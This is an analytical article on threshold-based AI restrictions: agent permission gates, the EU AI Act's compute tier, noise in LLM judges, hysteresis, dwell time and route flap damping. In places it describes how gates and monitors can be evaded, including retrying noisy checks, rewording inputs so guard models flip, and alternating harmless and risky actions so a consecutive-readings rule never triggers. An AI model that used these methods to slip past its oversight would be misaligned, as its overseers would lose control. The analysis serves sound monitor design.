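# Oscillation, hysteresis and cliff effects in threshold-triggered AI restrictions

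## How a risk score switches permissions on and off

Many restrictions on artificial intelligence (AI) depend on a single number. Security software blocks an AI system's action because a risk score is too high. A law gives extra duties to the developer of any model whose training took more than a set amount of computation. The number is the risk signal, r, and the value at which the restriction starts or ends is the threshold, T. The simplest rule connecting the two is:

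restrict if r ≥ T, otherwise allow.

The restriction depends only on whether r has reached T. A signal far below T brings no extra freedom, a signal far above T brings no heavier restriction, and earlier values of r have no effect. Some rules, including both examples below, restrict only above T and not at T itself, but this seldom matters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, defines a threshold in much the same way and notes the basic difficulty that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold draws a sharp boundary across them.

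The rule applies in two settings, runtime gates and tiers. A runtime gate is software that allows, limits or blocks an AI system's action or answer while the system is running. It makes a new decision on every request, usually in a fraction of a second. A tier is a legal or company category with its own duties or safeguards, and a model can stay in one for years.

### A runtime gate for AI agents

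An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send an email or change a database. Attackers can exploit this by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype gate against this and seven other kinds of attack. The agent can only propose an action, and separate software decides whether to run it.

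In the version that matters here, a request has to pass two tests. It must satisfy four fixed rules: the user's role permits the tool, only administrators touch restricted data, nobody reaches into another organisation's data, and a request made on someone else's behalf has a trust value of at least 0.65. It must also have a risk score R no higher than 75, where

R = 0.35 × prompt risk + 0.25 × user risk + 0.20 × compliance risk + 0.20 × 100 × (1 − trust).

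The three risk components range from 0 to 100, and trust ranges from 0 to 1. In the design, prompt risk comes from a classifier that reads the request and any retrieved text, user risk from signals about the account, and compliance risk from the sensitivity of the data. A request with a prompt risk of 90, user and compliance risks of 80, and trust of 0.7 scores 31.5 + 20 + 16 + 6 = 73.5, and it runs. If the user risk were 90 instead of 80, the score would be 76 and the gate would block the request.

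The team tried the gate on 2,000 synthetic requests, of which 1,093 were attacks and 555 were legitimate requests that a correct gate would permit. (The rest were harmless in intent but broke a rule.) Moving the threshold gave these results:

| Threshold | Attacks stopped | Legitimate requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 99.91% | 89.91% |
| 40 | 97.99% | 62.16% |
| 50 | 91.67% | 37.66% |
| 60 | 82.98% | 18.56% |
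| 75 | 74.57% | 4.68% |
| 90 | 73.65% | 3.60% |

Ali and colleagues chose a threshold of 75 because it was the strictest they tried that kept wrongful denials under 5%. Lowering it to 60 would have stopped 92 more attacks (8.42 percentage points) but denied 77 more legitimate requests (13.87 points). They conclude that an operator should set the threshold below 75 if one successful attack does more harm than about 0.84 wrongful denials.

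The number of legitimate requests denied for each attack stopped depends heavily on the mix of traffic. The test contained about two attacks for every legitimate request, and few real workplaces look like that. If one request in a thousand were an attack and the denial percentages stayed the same, moving the threshold from 75 to 60 would deny roughly 1,650 more legitimate requests for each additional attack it stopped. An operator who copied the threshold without checking its own traffic could block far more legitimate work than the test results suggest.

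The score also does less at a threshold of 75 than the table suggests. No attack scored above 84.8, so the bottom row shows what the fixed rules achieve alone. Adding the score at a threshold of 75 stopped ten more attacks and denied six more legitimate requests. The other 20 wrongful denials came from the trust floor of 0.65, which is also a threshold, but on a different number. The effect of a threshold of 75 depends on the formula for the score. When the team gave more weight to trust, no attack scored above 73.6, so the same threshold stopped none. The team generated the requests without fitting them to observed attacks, so the table is better evidence for the shape of the trade-off than for the rates a working gate would show.

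### A legal tier for large models

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses the same rule on a very different scale. Its signal is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) used to train a model. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This presumption places the model in the tier of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The provider may contest the presumption, and the European Commission may also add a model below the threshold to the tier.

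Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties, such as having a copyright policy. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists further duties for providers of models above the threshold: evaluating the model with adversarial testing, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and ensuring cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure.

"Cumulative" covers more than the main training run. *Recital 111*, also on the European Commission's site, includes the computation spent on synthetic data and on fine-tuning (later training that adapts a model). For many large language models a provider can estimate the main part by a short formula that appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025):

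C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens comes to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the line. One trillion more tokens brings it to 1.02 × 10^25, just over. It is hard to believe that 6% more text would turn an ordinary model into a systemically risky one, but it is enough to change the model's legal position.

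### Why rule-makers accept a crude number

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) separates three types of threshold by what they measure. A compute threshold concerns the computing resources used to train a model, which are a proxy for its capabilities or risk. A capability threshold concerns what the model can do, such as give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A risk threshold concerns the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

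Measures that are more closely tied to harm are harder to take. Developers can count compute fairly easily, but many high-compute models may be harmless. Capability tests are a better indicator of danger, but they don't account for how many people want to misuse a model or how well society can defend itself. Risk estimates would be the ideal basis for a decision, but for AI they are still highly unreliable, and a company that must stay under a risk threshold has a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute as an initial filter and capabilities as the main trigger for safety measures, with risk thresholds helping to decide where to set the capability thresholds.

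The agent gate does not fit neatly into this scheme. Its signal is called a "risk score", but Ali and colleagues say the weights and the threshold are policy settings, not probabilities. A score of 75 does not mean a 75% chance of harm, and it does not measure how bad the harm would be.

One reason for a legislature to attach serious duties to compute, the crudest of the three measures, is that it is simple to apply. The European Commission explained this when it set a lower cutoff, 10^23 FLOP, as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. Many companies have to work out whether the law covers them, so the conditions should be "simple to check". Compute combines model size and quantity of data into one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission admits that it is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

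Predictability is another reason, and probably the better one. A developer budgets for computation before training begins, so it can know in advance which duties will apply. Capability results are available only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. Bommasani and colleagues add that some obligations make little sense if they are triggered late, since a developer can hardly follow rules on handling training data if it learns after release that the rules applied.

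Outside checks on compute are not yet routine, which weakens the enforcement argument for a fixed compute threshold. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the difficulty of verifying both declared and undeclared training runs. A fixed number does leave less room for argument than a phrase like "advanced capabilities", and a data centre operator could in principle confirm how much computing a customer used. Such outside confirmation matters because a policy may fail when companies alone decide whether it covers them, as Bommasani and colleagues warn with an example from New York.

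The level of risk that a fixed cutoff corresponds to can also change over time because, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The consolidated text of July 2026 still had the original figure. Bommasani and colleagues advise against using compute alone and think it may work best as a low-effort first screen.

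### What can go wrong near the line

Even a well-chosen threshold can cause problems for cases close to it. If the signal hovers around T, the restriction may switch on and off repeatedly (flapping). If people know T and can affect the signal, they may keep it just below T, so that cases pile up on the favourable side (bunching). A very small change in the signal can also cause a very large change in permissions or duties (a cliff effect).

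Which of these appears depends largely on how noisy the signal is. In the experiments by Ali and colleagues, user risk was a random number between 0 and 100. Its weight was 0.25, so two otherwise identical requests could score up to 25 points apart. The request that scored 73.5 earlier would fail whenever its user risk came out above 86, or about 14 times in 100. Compute figures are noisy too. The European Commission accepts estimates within an error margin of 30%, so if a developer reports 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from about 6.7 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25. This noise makes the classification uncertain, but it doesn't make it switch back and forth, because nobody constantly re-estimates the compute.

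Another reason the AI Act's signal does not switch back and forth is that it cannot fall. Computation already used on a model stays in the total, so the signal can cross a fixed threshold only once. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, instead uses a signal that can fall. It places heavier duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and a platform can lose users as well as gain them. A gate's score can also rise or fall from one request to the next.

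Bunching just below a threshold requires control over the signal. The provider of a large model decides how much computation to buy, and the threshold is public, so it can plan to stay below it. The agent in the gate study has less control. It can choose which operation to request, and hostile text that it reads can raise the prompt risk, but the design does not let it set its own role, trust value or scores. Ali and colleagues assumed that this separation holds and did not test it. The protection would be much weaker if an attacker could find wording that the classifier scores as harmless.

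The speed of measurement also affects how often permissions can switch. The gate's rule and score checks took under a microsecond for a typical request, and a version that also verified credentials and signed a record of every decision took about a tenth of a millisecond. A gate that fast can change its decision many times before a person notices, and an agent can try again immediately after a denial. Training compute accumulates over weeks or months, which leaves little opportunity for rapid switching and plenty of time for planning.

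The last property is how much changes when a score crosses the line. A one-point difference may set the user back a minute if the gate blocks a single request to read a file, but it would do far more harm if the gate suspended the whole account. Ali and colleagues suggest stricter thresholds for tools that change something than for tools that only read. At 10^25 FLOP a whole set of duties applies at once, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, its options include demanding access to a model, fining its provider up to 3% of global annual turnover, and having the model withdrawn from the market. The more a company stands to lose by crossing the line, the more it can justify spending to stay below it.

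## Why a noisy score makes a gate flip

A gate can switch back and forth even when the true risk never changes. If that risk is close to the threshold, small variations in the score from one reading to the next are enough to flip the gate.

Suppose an agent repeats the same action 1,000 times and a gate scores it each time. Each score is

r = μ + ε,

where μ is the fixed true value and ε is noise that averages zero and takes a new random value at every check. Let p be the chance that a reading lies above the threshold. Two consecutive readings disagree if the first is above and the second below, which has probability p(1 − p), or the other way round, which has the same probability. So the gate changes state between one check and the next with probability

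2p(1 − p).

If the noise is normally distributed, p depends only on how far μ is from the threshold, measured in standard deviations of the noise (σ).

| True value | Checks that end in a restriction | Expected flips in 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| On the threshold | 50% | 500 |
| 1σ below | 15.9% | 267 |
| 2σ below | 2.3% | 44 |
| 3σ below | 0.13% | 3 |

A true value above the threshold gives the same number of flips as one the same distance below it. When the true value is 1σ below, the gate restricts the user at about 159 of the 1,000 checks, in roughly 133 episodes that mostly last a single check. A user would lose the permission and get it back every seven or eight actions.

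A margin in points means little unless the operator knows the size of the noise, σ. When the true score is five points under the threshold, the gate almost never flips if σ is one point, but flips about 427 times in 1,000 if σ is ten points. In the agent gate by Ali and colleagues, the sample request that fails 14 times in 100 would change outcome about 240 times in 1,000 submissions if each submission came with a new random user risk.

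### When the noise is correlated

That last condition is unrealistic, because a real account's risk is unlikely to jump from 10 to 90 between two requests a second apart. If errors persist from one check to the next, a reading above the threshold is usually followed by another, and the gate flips less often. For normal noise and a true value exactly on the threshold, the chance of a flip is arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between consecutive readings. This gives the 500 flips in the table when ρ = 0, about 144 when ρ = 0.9, and about 45 when ρ = 0.99. The gate still restricts half of all checks, but in longer stretches.

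For a signal that varies smoothly over time, Rice's formula, which Stephen Rice published in 1944, gives the expected number of crossings per unit of time:

N(T) = ∫ |v| f(T, v) dv.

Here v is the signal's rate of change and f is the joint probability density of the signal and its rate of change. In words, crossings are frequent if the signal spends much of its time near the threshold and moves fast when it is there. For normally distributed noise the formula becomes

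N(T) = (1/π) × √(−ρ″(0)) × exp(−(T − μ)² / 2σ²).

The square root measures how fast the signal fluctuates, where ρ″(0) is the second derivative, at zero delay, of the correlation between the signal and a delayed copy of itself. The exponential measures how close the true value is to the threshold. A score that crosses its own average 60 times an hour would cross a threshold 1σ away about 36 times an hour, and a threshold 2σ away about 8 times.

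In the independent-noise model, doubling the number of checks doubles the number of flips, but in the smooth-signal model, extra checks stop adding flips once they come faster than the signal's own fluctuations. A gate that checks often therefore flips most when each check adds an independent error, as a call to a language model can.

With a very persistent signal, a monitor may hardly ever flap and still be useless. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) examines monitors that add up signs of risk and let old ones fade at a rate set by the clock. In a fast loop, where an agent's actions can be seconds apart, the evidence builds up faster than it fades, so the alarm stays on. When a human has to approve each step, actions can be minutes apart, and the evidence fades before it can build up, so the alarm never sounds. In the experiments, the switch from one condition to the other happened within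 a tenfold change in the time between actions.

### How much AI scores vary on the same input

Many risk scores come from a language model used as a judge, which reads a request or a record of an agent's actions and returns a score or a verdict. The operator can set the model's "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely word, so identical inputs should give identical outputs.

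In practice, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and what else is in the batch can slightly change the arithmetic. *GYROval* (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different outputs. With software that removed the effect of batching, all 1,000 outputs were identical. Settings that enforce repeatability reduce the system's throughput by about a third, and commercial services that host models do not guarantee repeatable outputs.

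Differently worded outputs can still contain the same verdict, so what matters for a gate is how often the verdict changes. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, measured this for judges that label an agent's behaviour safe or unsafe under a written policy. They ran each identical prompt three times at temperature 0. The share of verdict pairs that disagreed, which estimates 2p(1 − p) averaged over cases, ranged from 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. It was 6.3% for GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger model, so greater capability does not seem to guarantee steadier verdicts. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), another test of agent safety, three judges each gave the same safety verdict in all three runs on 94% to 99% of samples.

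These averages combine cases with very different flip rates. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four judges compare pairs of chatbot answers ten times at temperature 0. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, flipped on 4.9% of verdicts in one benchmark, but on about 40% among the items where its verdict ever changed, which implies that roughly one item in eight produced all the flips. At temperature 1, two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had a mean flip rate of about 14%, with many questions at zero and one at 56%. Both studies concern the quality of answers, not risk, but the noise model predicts this pattern, with most cases far from the threshold and a few almost on it.

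Ayyagari also found that the noise mostly averaged out in the main judge's rankings, which pool hundreds of verdicts. A gate acts on each verdict separately, so its decisions don't benefit from this averaging.

Operators can remove some of the noise by lowering the judge's temperature. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, running the judges at 0.7 instead of 0 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) argue in *Rating Roulette* that turning the randomness off makes judges agree less with humans, but their figures for one summary-checking task show only a small loss. Accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points lower than in an average single run with the randomness on, and 1.4 to 3 points lower than with a majority vote over three runs. Lowering the temperature also doesn't correct a judge that is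 consistently wrong. The essay judges kept their individual tendencies to mark harshly or generously at both settings.

Some gates rely on the main model to refuse dangerous requests, and refusals vary too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, depending on the model, 5% to 12% of prompts got both a refusal and an answer across five random seeds at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the range was 12% to 24%. Part of that variation came from the judge that classified the responses.

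There is also strong evidence that a model-based gate need not flap on identical input, even when the cases are hard. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) describes a test that repeated each of 100 contested content-moderation cases 1,000 times at a temperature of 0.1. No decision changed, although the model's stated reasons were unstable in half of the cases.

*BELLS-O* (2026) provides weaker evidence that moderation decisions are stable. It reports five runs of each of 45 moderation set-ups, and the standard deviation of accuracy never exceeded 0.0074. But accuracy is an average, so flips in opposite directions cancel out. If a system decided 70 of 1,400 prompts by tossing a coin, the standard deviation of its accuracy would be only about 0.003. Accuracy can therefore stay steady while decisions on 5% of prompts keep flipping.

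### Rewording the input

Agents seldom submit exactly the same text twice, so sensitivity to wording probably matters more than noise on identical input. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested six guard models, which are small models that score whether an answer is safe. They had another model paraphrase answers, kept the paraphrases it judged to have the same meaning, and checked whether any moved the score across the threshold of 0.5. For example, one guard scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 (safe) and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41 (unsafe).

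At least one paraphrase flipped the label for 24% to 83% of answers that originally scored between 0.25 and 0.75, depending on the guard. The figure was under 1% for answers that scored 0.75 or more, but 36% to 75% for answers that scored 0.25 or less, which the guards had labelled unsafe with high confidence. Noise of one fixed size cannot explain this difference between high and low scores. An operator who measures σ on safe traffic could therefore badly underestimate it elsewhere. These percentages overstate the risk from a single rewording, because one flip anywhere in a set of paraphrases was enough to count. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, since a small model checked them.

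The policy's wording also affects verdicts. When Weng and colleagues moved a policy's exceptions to the front without changing its content, up to 9.1% more verdicts flipped than on plain reruns. GPT-5.6-sol showed no such increase. Operators rarely rewrite a policy, so this would usually shift the score once rather than make it oscillate. Irrelevant details such as version tags and audit timestamps are more worrying, because a timestamp can change at every check. Adding such details to the policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts.

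### Chattering alarms in industry

Operators of power stations and refineries have dealt with the same problem for decades. Their alarms usually compare a measurement, such as a temperature, with a fixed limit. The American standard for alarm systems, ISA-18.2, defines a chattering alarm as one that repeatedly moves between the alarm and normal states in a short time. To find such alarms, Octave's *Taming the wild alarm system* suggests starting with any alarm that occurs and clears three or more times within a minute.

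*An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) describes an alarm at a Chinese power plant that sounded whenever the gap between the hottest and coolest of 54 temperature sensors exceeded 8 °C. Sensor noise set it off 105 times in one hour, and no alarm lasted more than two one-second readings. The simple model fits this well. With independent noise around a steady value 1.9σ below the limit, the 3,600 readings in an hour would produce about 105 alarms, nearly all one or two readings long.

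Chattering accounts for a large part of all alarms. Wang and colleagues cite one estimate of 10% to 60% and an analysis of 75 alarm systems that found an average of over 70%. Noise causes some of this chattering, but equipment that keeps switching on and off can also drive a measurement back and forth across its limit. A few bad alarms can dominate a control room. Emerson, a maker of control systems, lists typical targets of no chattering or fleeting alarms, with action to be taken when there are more than five.

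Operators respond by paying less attention. The International Society of Automation (ISA), which publishes the American standard, says that an operator who acknowledges an alarm with their back to the console is probably dealing with a chattering one. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, reviews older research which found that when a measurement hovers near its limit, operators learn to assume the next alarm is false. They also tend to acknowledge oscillating alarms before finding out where they come from, which can let a dangerous condition develop. A 1983 study found that only 7% of alarms led to any action.

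In their own experiment, 45 volunteers had to pick out target alarms from a stream of messages. They did worse when messages came every second than when they came every four or eight seconds, but the share of messages that were targets (2%, 6% or 10%) made no significant difference. With only five people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, it suggests that flapping does harm partly because alarms arrive so quickly.

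### What flapping costs an AI system

The drawbacks for AI agents are mostly inferred from how gates work. When a gate denies a call in one of the tests by Ali and colleagues, the agent receives an error with the reason and may then retry, choose another action or stop. Ali and colleagues replayed recorded calls instead of running a live agent, so they did not measure how often agents make each choice.

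Even rare false blocks could add up over a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a true risk 2σ below the threshold. If the noise is independent from step to step, the gate would block any one step only 2.3% of the time, but it would block at least one step in 37% of tasks. A block partway through could leave things worse than if the gate had refused the whole task at the start. An agent that moves files might copy them and then lose permission to delete the originals, or it might cancel a booking and then be unable to make the new one.

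Flapping also weakens the gate against real threats. The gate blocks an action whose true risk is 1σ above the threshold 84% of the time on a single attempt. If the agent may try five times and the noise is independent between attempts, it has a 58% chance of getting through at least once. Correlated noise would reduce that chance, but rewording between attempts could make the noise more independent again.

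When a gate passes risky actions to a human reviewer, flipping is also likely to make the reviewer ignore warnings, because someone who has seen the same harmless action flagged, cleared and flagged again has good reason to stop reading them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates reviewer fatigue with 125 agent actions and a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 reviews and then steadily less so. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of dangerous actions through, compared with 42% when the gate sent only 64% of actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to real people, so the result shows that extra warnings could make a system less safe, but not how often they do. The industrial evidence makes the assumption plausible.

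Some designers of AI systems already expect this problem. The *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) calls it "decision jitter" and sets separate thresholds for entering and leaving its alert states.

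## Separate thresholds, waiting periods and smoothing

Separate thresholds for entering and leaving a state are an old idea in electronics. In 1938 Otto Schmitt published a circuit, now known as the Schmitt trigger, that turns on when its input voltage rises past one level and turns off only when the voltage falls past a lower one. Many thermostats also use two thresholds. A thermostat set to 20 °C might start the heating at 19 °C, stop it at 21 °C, and leave it as it is in between.

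An AI gate can follow the same rule with an upper threshold U and a lower threshold L:

restrict if r ≥ U, allow if r ≤ L, otherwise keep the current state.

Engineers call this hysteresis because the state now depends on past scores as well as the present one. The range between L and U is the hysteresis band.

In the earlier example, an agent repeated one action, and every score was a constant true value plus independent noise. Suppose the true value lies midway between L and U. The gate switches from allowing the action to restricting it only when a score is at or above U, and switches back only when a score is at or below L. These two events are equally likely, so the chance of a switch at any check is the chance that the noise exceeds half the width of the band.

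| Distance from the true value to each threshold | Chance of a switch per check | Expected flips in 1,000 checks | Average length of each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 15.9% | 159 | 6 checks |
| 2σ | 2.3% | 23 | 44 checks |
| 3σ | 0.13% | 1 | 741 checks |

A single threshold at the same true value would give 500 flips. If a is the chance of a reading at or above U and b is the chance of a reading at or below L, the long-run rate of flips is 2ab/(a + b). With normal noise, this rate is highest when the true value is at the midpoint of the band.

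With the band in this example, the gate still restricts the action half the time, but in fewer and longer spells, as with correlated noise. That is probably easier for users, and an agent is more likely to finish a task between spells, but the gate blocks just as much harmless work.

An operator also has to decide where to put the band. Suppose it keeps the old threshold T as the upper limit and adds a lower one 2σ beneath it. A harmless action with a true risk 1σ below T then fails 50% of checks, up from 15.9%, because a restriction that starts by accident takes several checks to end. If the operator instead keeps T as the lower limit and sets the upper one 2σ above it, the same action fails only 0.16% of checks. But an action with a true risk 1σ above T is then allowed half the time, up from 16%.

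Hysteresis has a drawback even without noise, since a real rise in risk that ends inside the band doesn't trigger a restriction. With L = 70 and U = 80, an agent whose risk climbs from 40 to 78 keeps all its permissions, while an agent that peaked at 81 and fell back to 78 stays restricted. This is called path dependence, because the two agents have the same score but are treated differently based on their histories. There may be good reasons for it, but to explain a decision later, an operator will need a record of the gate's earlier state as well as the score.

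### Waiting periods

Another remedy is to make the gate stay in its new state for a minimum time τ, the dwell time, after every switch, regardless of the score. The gate can then switch at most 1 + t/τ times in any period of length t. For example, a gate that checks the score once a second and has a dwell time of 60 seconds can switch at most 17 times in 1,000 seconds.

If a real emergency arises just after the gate restores a permission, up to a minute may pass before the gate can react. A designer can avoid this by applying the wait only to lifting restrictions, so that agents lose authority quickly and regain it slowly. The wait also prolongs accidental restrictions, since one bad reading can restrict a user for a full minute.

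A strict dwell time is awkward when real changes come in clusters, for example when an agent moves in and out of a sensitive folder. The average dwell time is a looser version that limits the number of switches N in every period of length t:

N ≤ N0 + t/τ.

Tanwani (2022), in *ISS of Switched Systems under Dwell-Time Conditions*, credits Morse with formulating dwell time in 1996, and Hespanha and Morse with using average dwell time to study stability in 1999. Average dwell time limits a gate to N0 switches plus one for each period τ, and ordinary dwell time is the case N0 = 1. With N0 = 5 and τ = 60 seconds, a gate may switch five times in quick succession but no more than 65 times in an hour. An operator could implement this as an allowance of five switches, where the gate uses one each time it changes state and regains one a minute up to a maximum of five. A cautious design would reserve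 the last switch for starting a restriction.

### Why fast switching can make a system unstable

Dwell time, the time between switches, matters in control theory because rapid switching can make a system unstable. This can happen even when each of two controllers would steady a machine on its own. A stable controller eventually brings the machine back to its target, but it may push it further away first. If every switch comes just as that outward push ends, the next push begins before the machine can recover, and its swings grow wider.

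Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, apply this theory to AI agents that choose between controllers while a machine is running. Their proof follows a quantity V, which measures how far the system is from its target. Under either controller V shrinks at a rate of at least γ. Each controller has its own version of V, however, and changing from one to the other can multiply the figure by up to ν. After time t and N switches,

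V(t) ≤ ν^N × e^(−γt) × V(0).

Substituting the limit on N from the average dwell time gives

V(t) ≤ ν^N0 × e^(−(γ − ln ν/τ)t) × V(0).

The distance therefore shrinks to zero whenever τ is greater than ln ν/γ. The initial burst of N0 switches only multiplies the result by a constant. In the simulated example, γ is 0.609 per second and ν is 2.2, so the controllers need about 1.3 seconds between switches on average. The simulations became unstable at about that point. In general the condition is cautious, and faster switching may also be safe.

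Delay makes the requirement stricter. In the formula, a decision delay of d seconds reduces γ by βd, with β = 2.5 in this example. A delay of 0.1 seconds therefore raises the minimum dwell time from 1.3 to about 2.2 seconds, and if the delay exceeds 0.25 seconds, no dwell time gives a guarantee. A language model that takes several seconds to choose a controller would far exceed that limit. These figures come from one small simulated system, but the direction of the effect is general.

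In *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025) give a counterexample in which a waiting time τ is safe as a strict minimum but not as an average. A designer who replaces a strict minimum with an average should therefore recheck the stability argument.

The stability result matters for a permission gate only if a restriction changes the agent's later behaviour, and therefore the score. Otherwise, fast switching is merely a nuisance.

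Eslami and Yu also show that a hysteresis band can guarantee a dwell time without any clock. To switch and switch back, the score has to cross the whole band. If the band is 2h wide and the score can move no faster than M per second, the crossing takes at least

2h/M seconds.

If the thresholds are 70 and 80 and the score can move at most two points a second, at least five seconds must pass between switches. This guarantee depends entirely on the speed limit. A noisy judge's score can jump from 65 to 85 between one check and the next, in which case the band no longer guarantees any delay between switches. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that their assumptions may be hard to verify for systems that include large language models.

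There is also little evidence yet on how waiting periods work in deployed AI agents. Eslami and Yu tested theirs on simulated systems with two variables. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) presents a design for company IT run by AI agents and covers dwell time and delay in an appendix, but all the book's performance figures are targets.

### Averaging and consecutive readings

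An operator can also reduce the noise before comparing the score with the threshold. The simplest way is to average the last n scores. If the errors are independent, this divides the noise by √n. With four readings, a true value 1σ below the threshold behaves as if it were 2σ below, and the chance of a restriction at any check falls from 15.9% to 2.3%. Averaging helps less when the true value is exactly on the threshold. The gate still imposes a restriction at half of all checks, though it flips about 230 times per 1,000 checks instead of 500.

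Exponential smoothing does almost the same job and needs only one stored number:

new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × latest score.

Smoothing with a weight of α = 0.2 reduces independent noise as much as averaging nine readings. Smoothing also limits how far the average can move per check, which the hysteresis guarantee depends on. If scores run from 0 to 100 and α is 0.02, the average can move at most two points per check, so it takes at least five checks to cross a ten-point band.

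Averaging delays the response. Suppose an agent's score is normally 40, the threshold is 75, and the score jumps to 95 and stays there. A plain gate reacts at the first check. An average of nine readings reaches the threshold at the sixth check, and an exponential average with α = 0.2 reaches it at the fifth. A single reading of 95 between normal ones never raises either average above 51, so averaging over successive actions is a poor defence against harm that takes only one action, such as deleting a database. It is safer to score the same action several times before it runs and average those scores. This multiplies the cost of running the judge and, like a lower temperature, does not correct a judge that is consistently too lenient.

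A consecutive-readings rule starts a restriction only after k readings in a row at or above the threshold, and lifts it only after k in a row below. If each reading has an independent chance p of being above, the average number of checks before a restriction starts is

(p^(−k) − 1)/(1 − p).

A restriction can be set to trigger only after k consecutive readings above the threshold. If measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, a true risk 2σ below the threshold causes a false trigger after an average of 44 checks when k = 1 and about 87,000 when k = 3. However, a real rise in risk must last for at least k checks before the restriction triggers. When k = 3, an agent that knows the rule could avoid the restriction indefinitely by taking a harmless action after every two risky ones.

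The next table compares all these rules when the true risk is 1σ below the old threshold T and the noise is independent. For the last column, the true risk jumps to 1σ above T while the agent still has its permission.

| Rule | Flips in 1,000 checks | Harmless checks restricted | Checks until a restriction starts after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at T | 267 | 15.9% | 1.2 on average |
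| Thresholds 1σ above and below T | 44 | 4.4% | 2 on average |
| Dwell time of 60 checks | 16 | 48% | up to about 60 |
| Average of 4 readings | about 28 | 2.3% | about 2.5 on average |
| 3 readings in a row | 7 | 1.4% | 4.3 on average |

The dwell time does badly here. It cuts the flips to 16 but triples the share of harmless checks that end in a restriction, because the gate acts on one noisy reading and then cannot change for 60 checks. It works better combined with another rule than alone. The last two rows look best partly because the example assumes independent noise. If one cause pushes several readings up together, three high readings in a row are little better evidence than one.

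### Route flap damping on the internet

Internet engineers have tried combining these remedies on a very large scale. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks, whose routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce routes to the blocks of addresses they can reach. When a link fails, a router withdraws the routes that used it, and when the link recovers, it announces them again. A faulty link can make a route come and go continually, which engineers call route flapping. Each change spreads to other networks, whose routers have to recalculate their paths.

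In the mid-1990s many routers were too weak for their load. *BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan, 1998) describes how one overloaded router could fail and add to the load on others, which might then fail too. In the worst case, which operators had already seen, the failures kept causing one another.

A fixed waiting period was a poor solution because, as Villamizar and colleagues explain, it would have to last from tens of minutes to hours to damp real flapping, and it would delay changes to every route, including those with no history of trouble. They wanted a rule that would let normally stable routes change quickly and hold back only the routes that kept changing.

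Their method, route flap damping, keeps a penalty for each route:

1. Every withdrawal adds a fixed amount to the penalty.
2. Between changes the penalty decays exponentially, halving after each half-life H.
3. When the penalty exceeds the suppress threshold, the router stops using the route.
4. When the penalty falls below a lower reuse threshold, the router may use the route again.
5. A maximum suppression time limits the punishment, however bad the history.

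This combines hysteresis with a form of smoothing applied to the route's instability. A route that has been down all day gains no further penalty, while one that fails briefly every minute soon gains a large one. The router needs to store only the penalty and the time of the last update, because it can calculate the decay in one step when the next change arrives. By design, a withdrawal takes effect at once and only the route's return is delayed.

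If a route is suppressed with penalty P and stays quiet, the wait until the penalty reaches the reuse threshold R is

H × log2(P/R).

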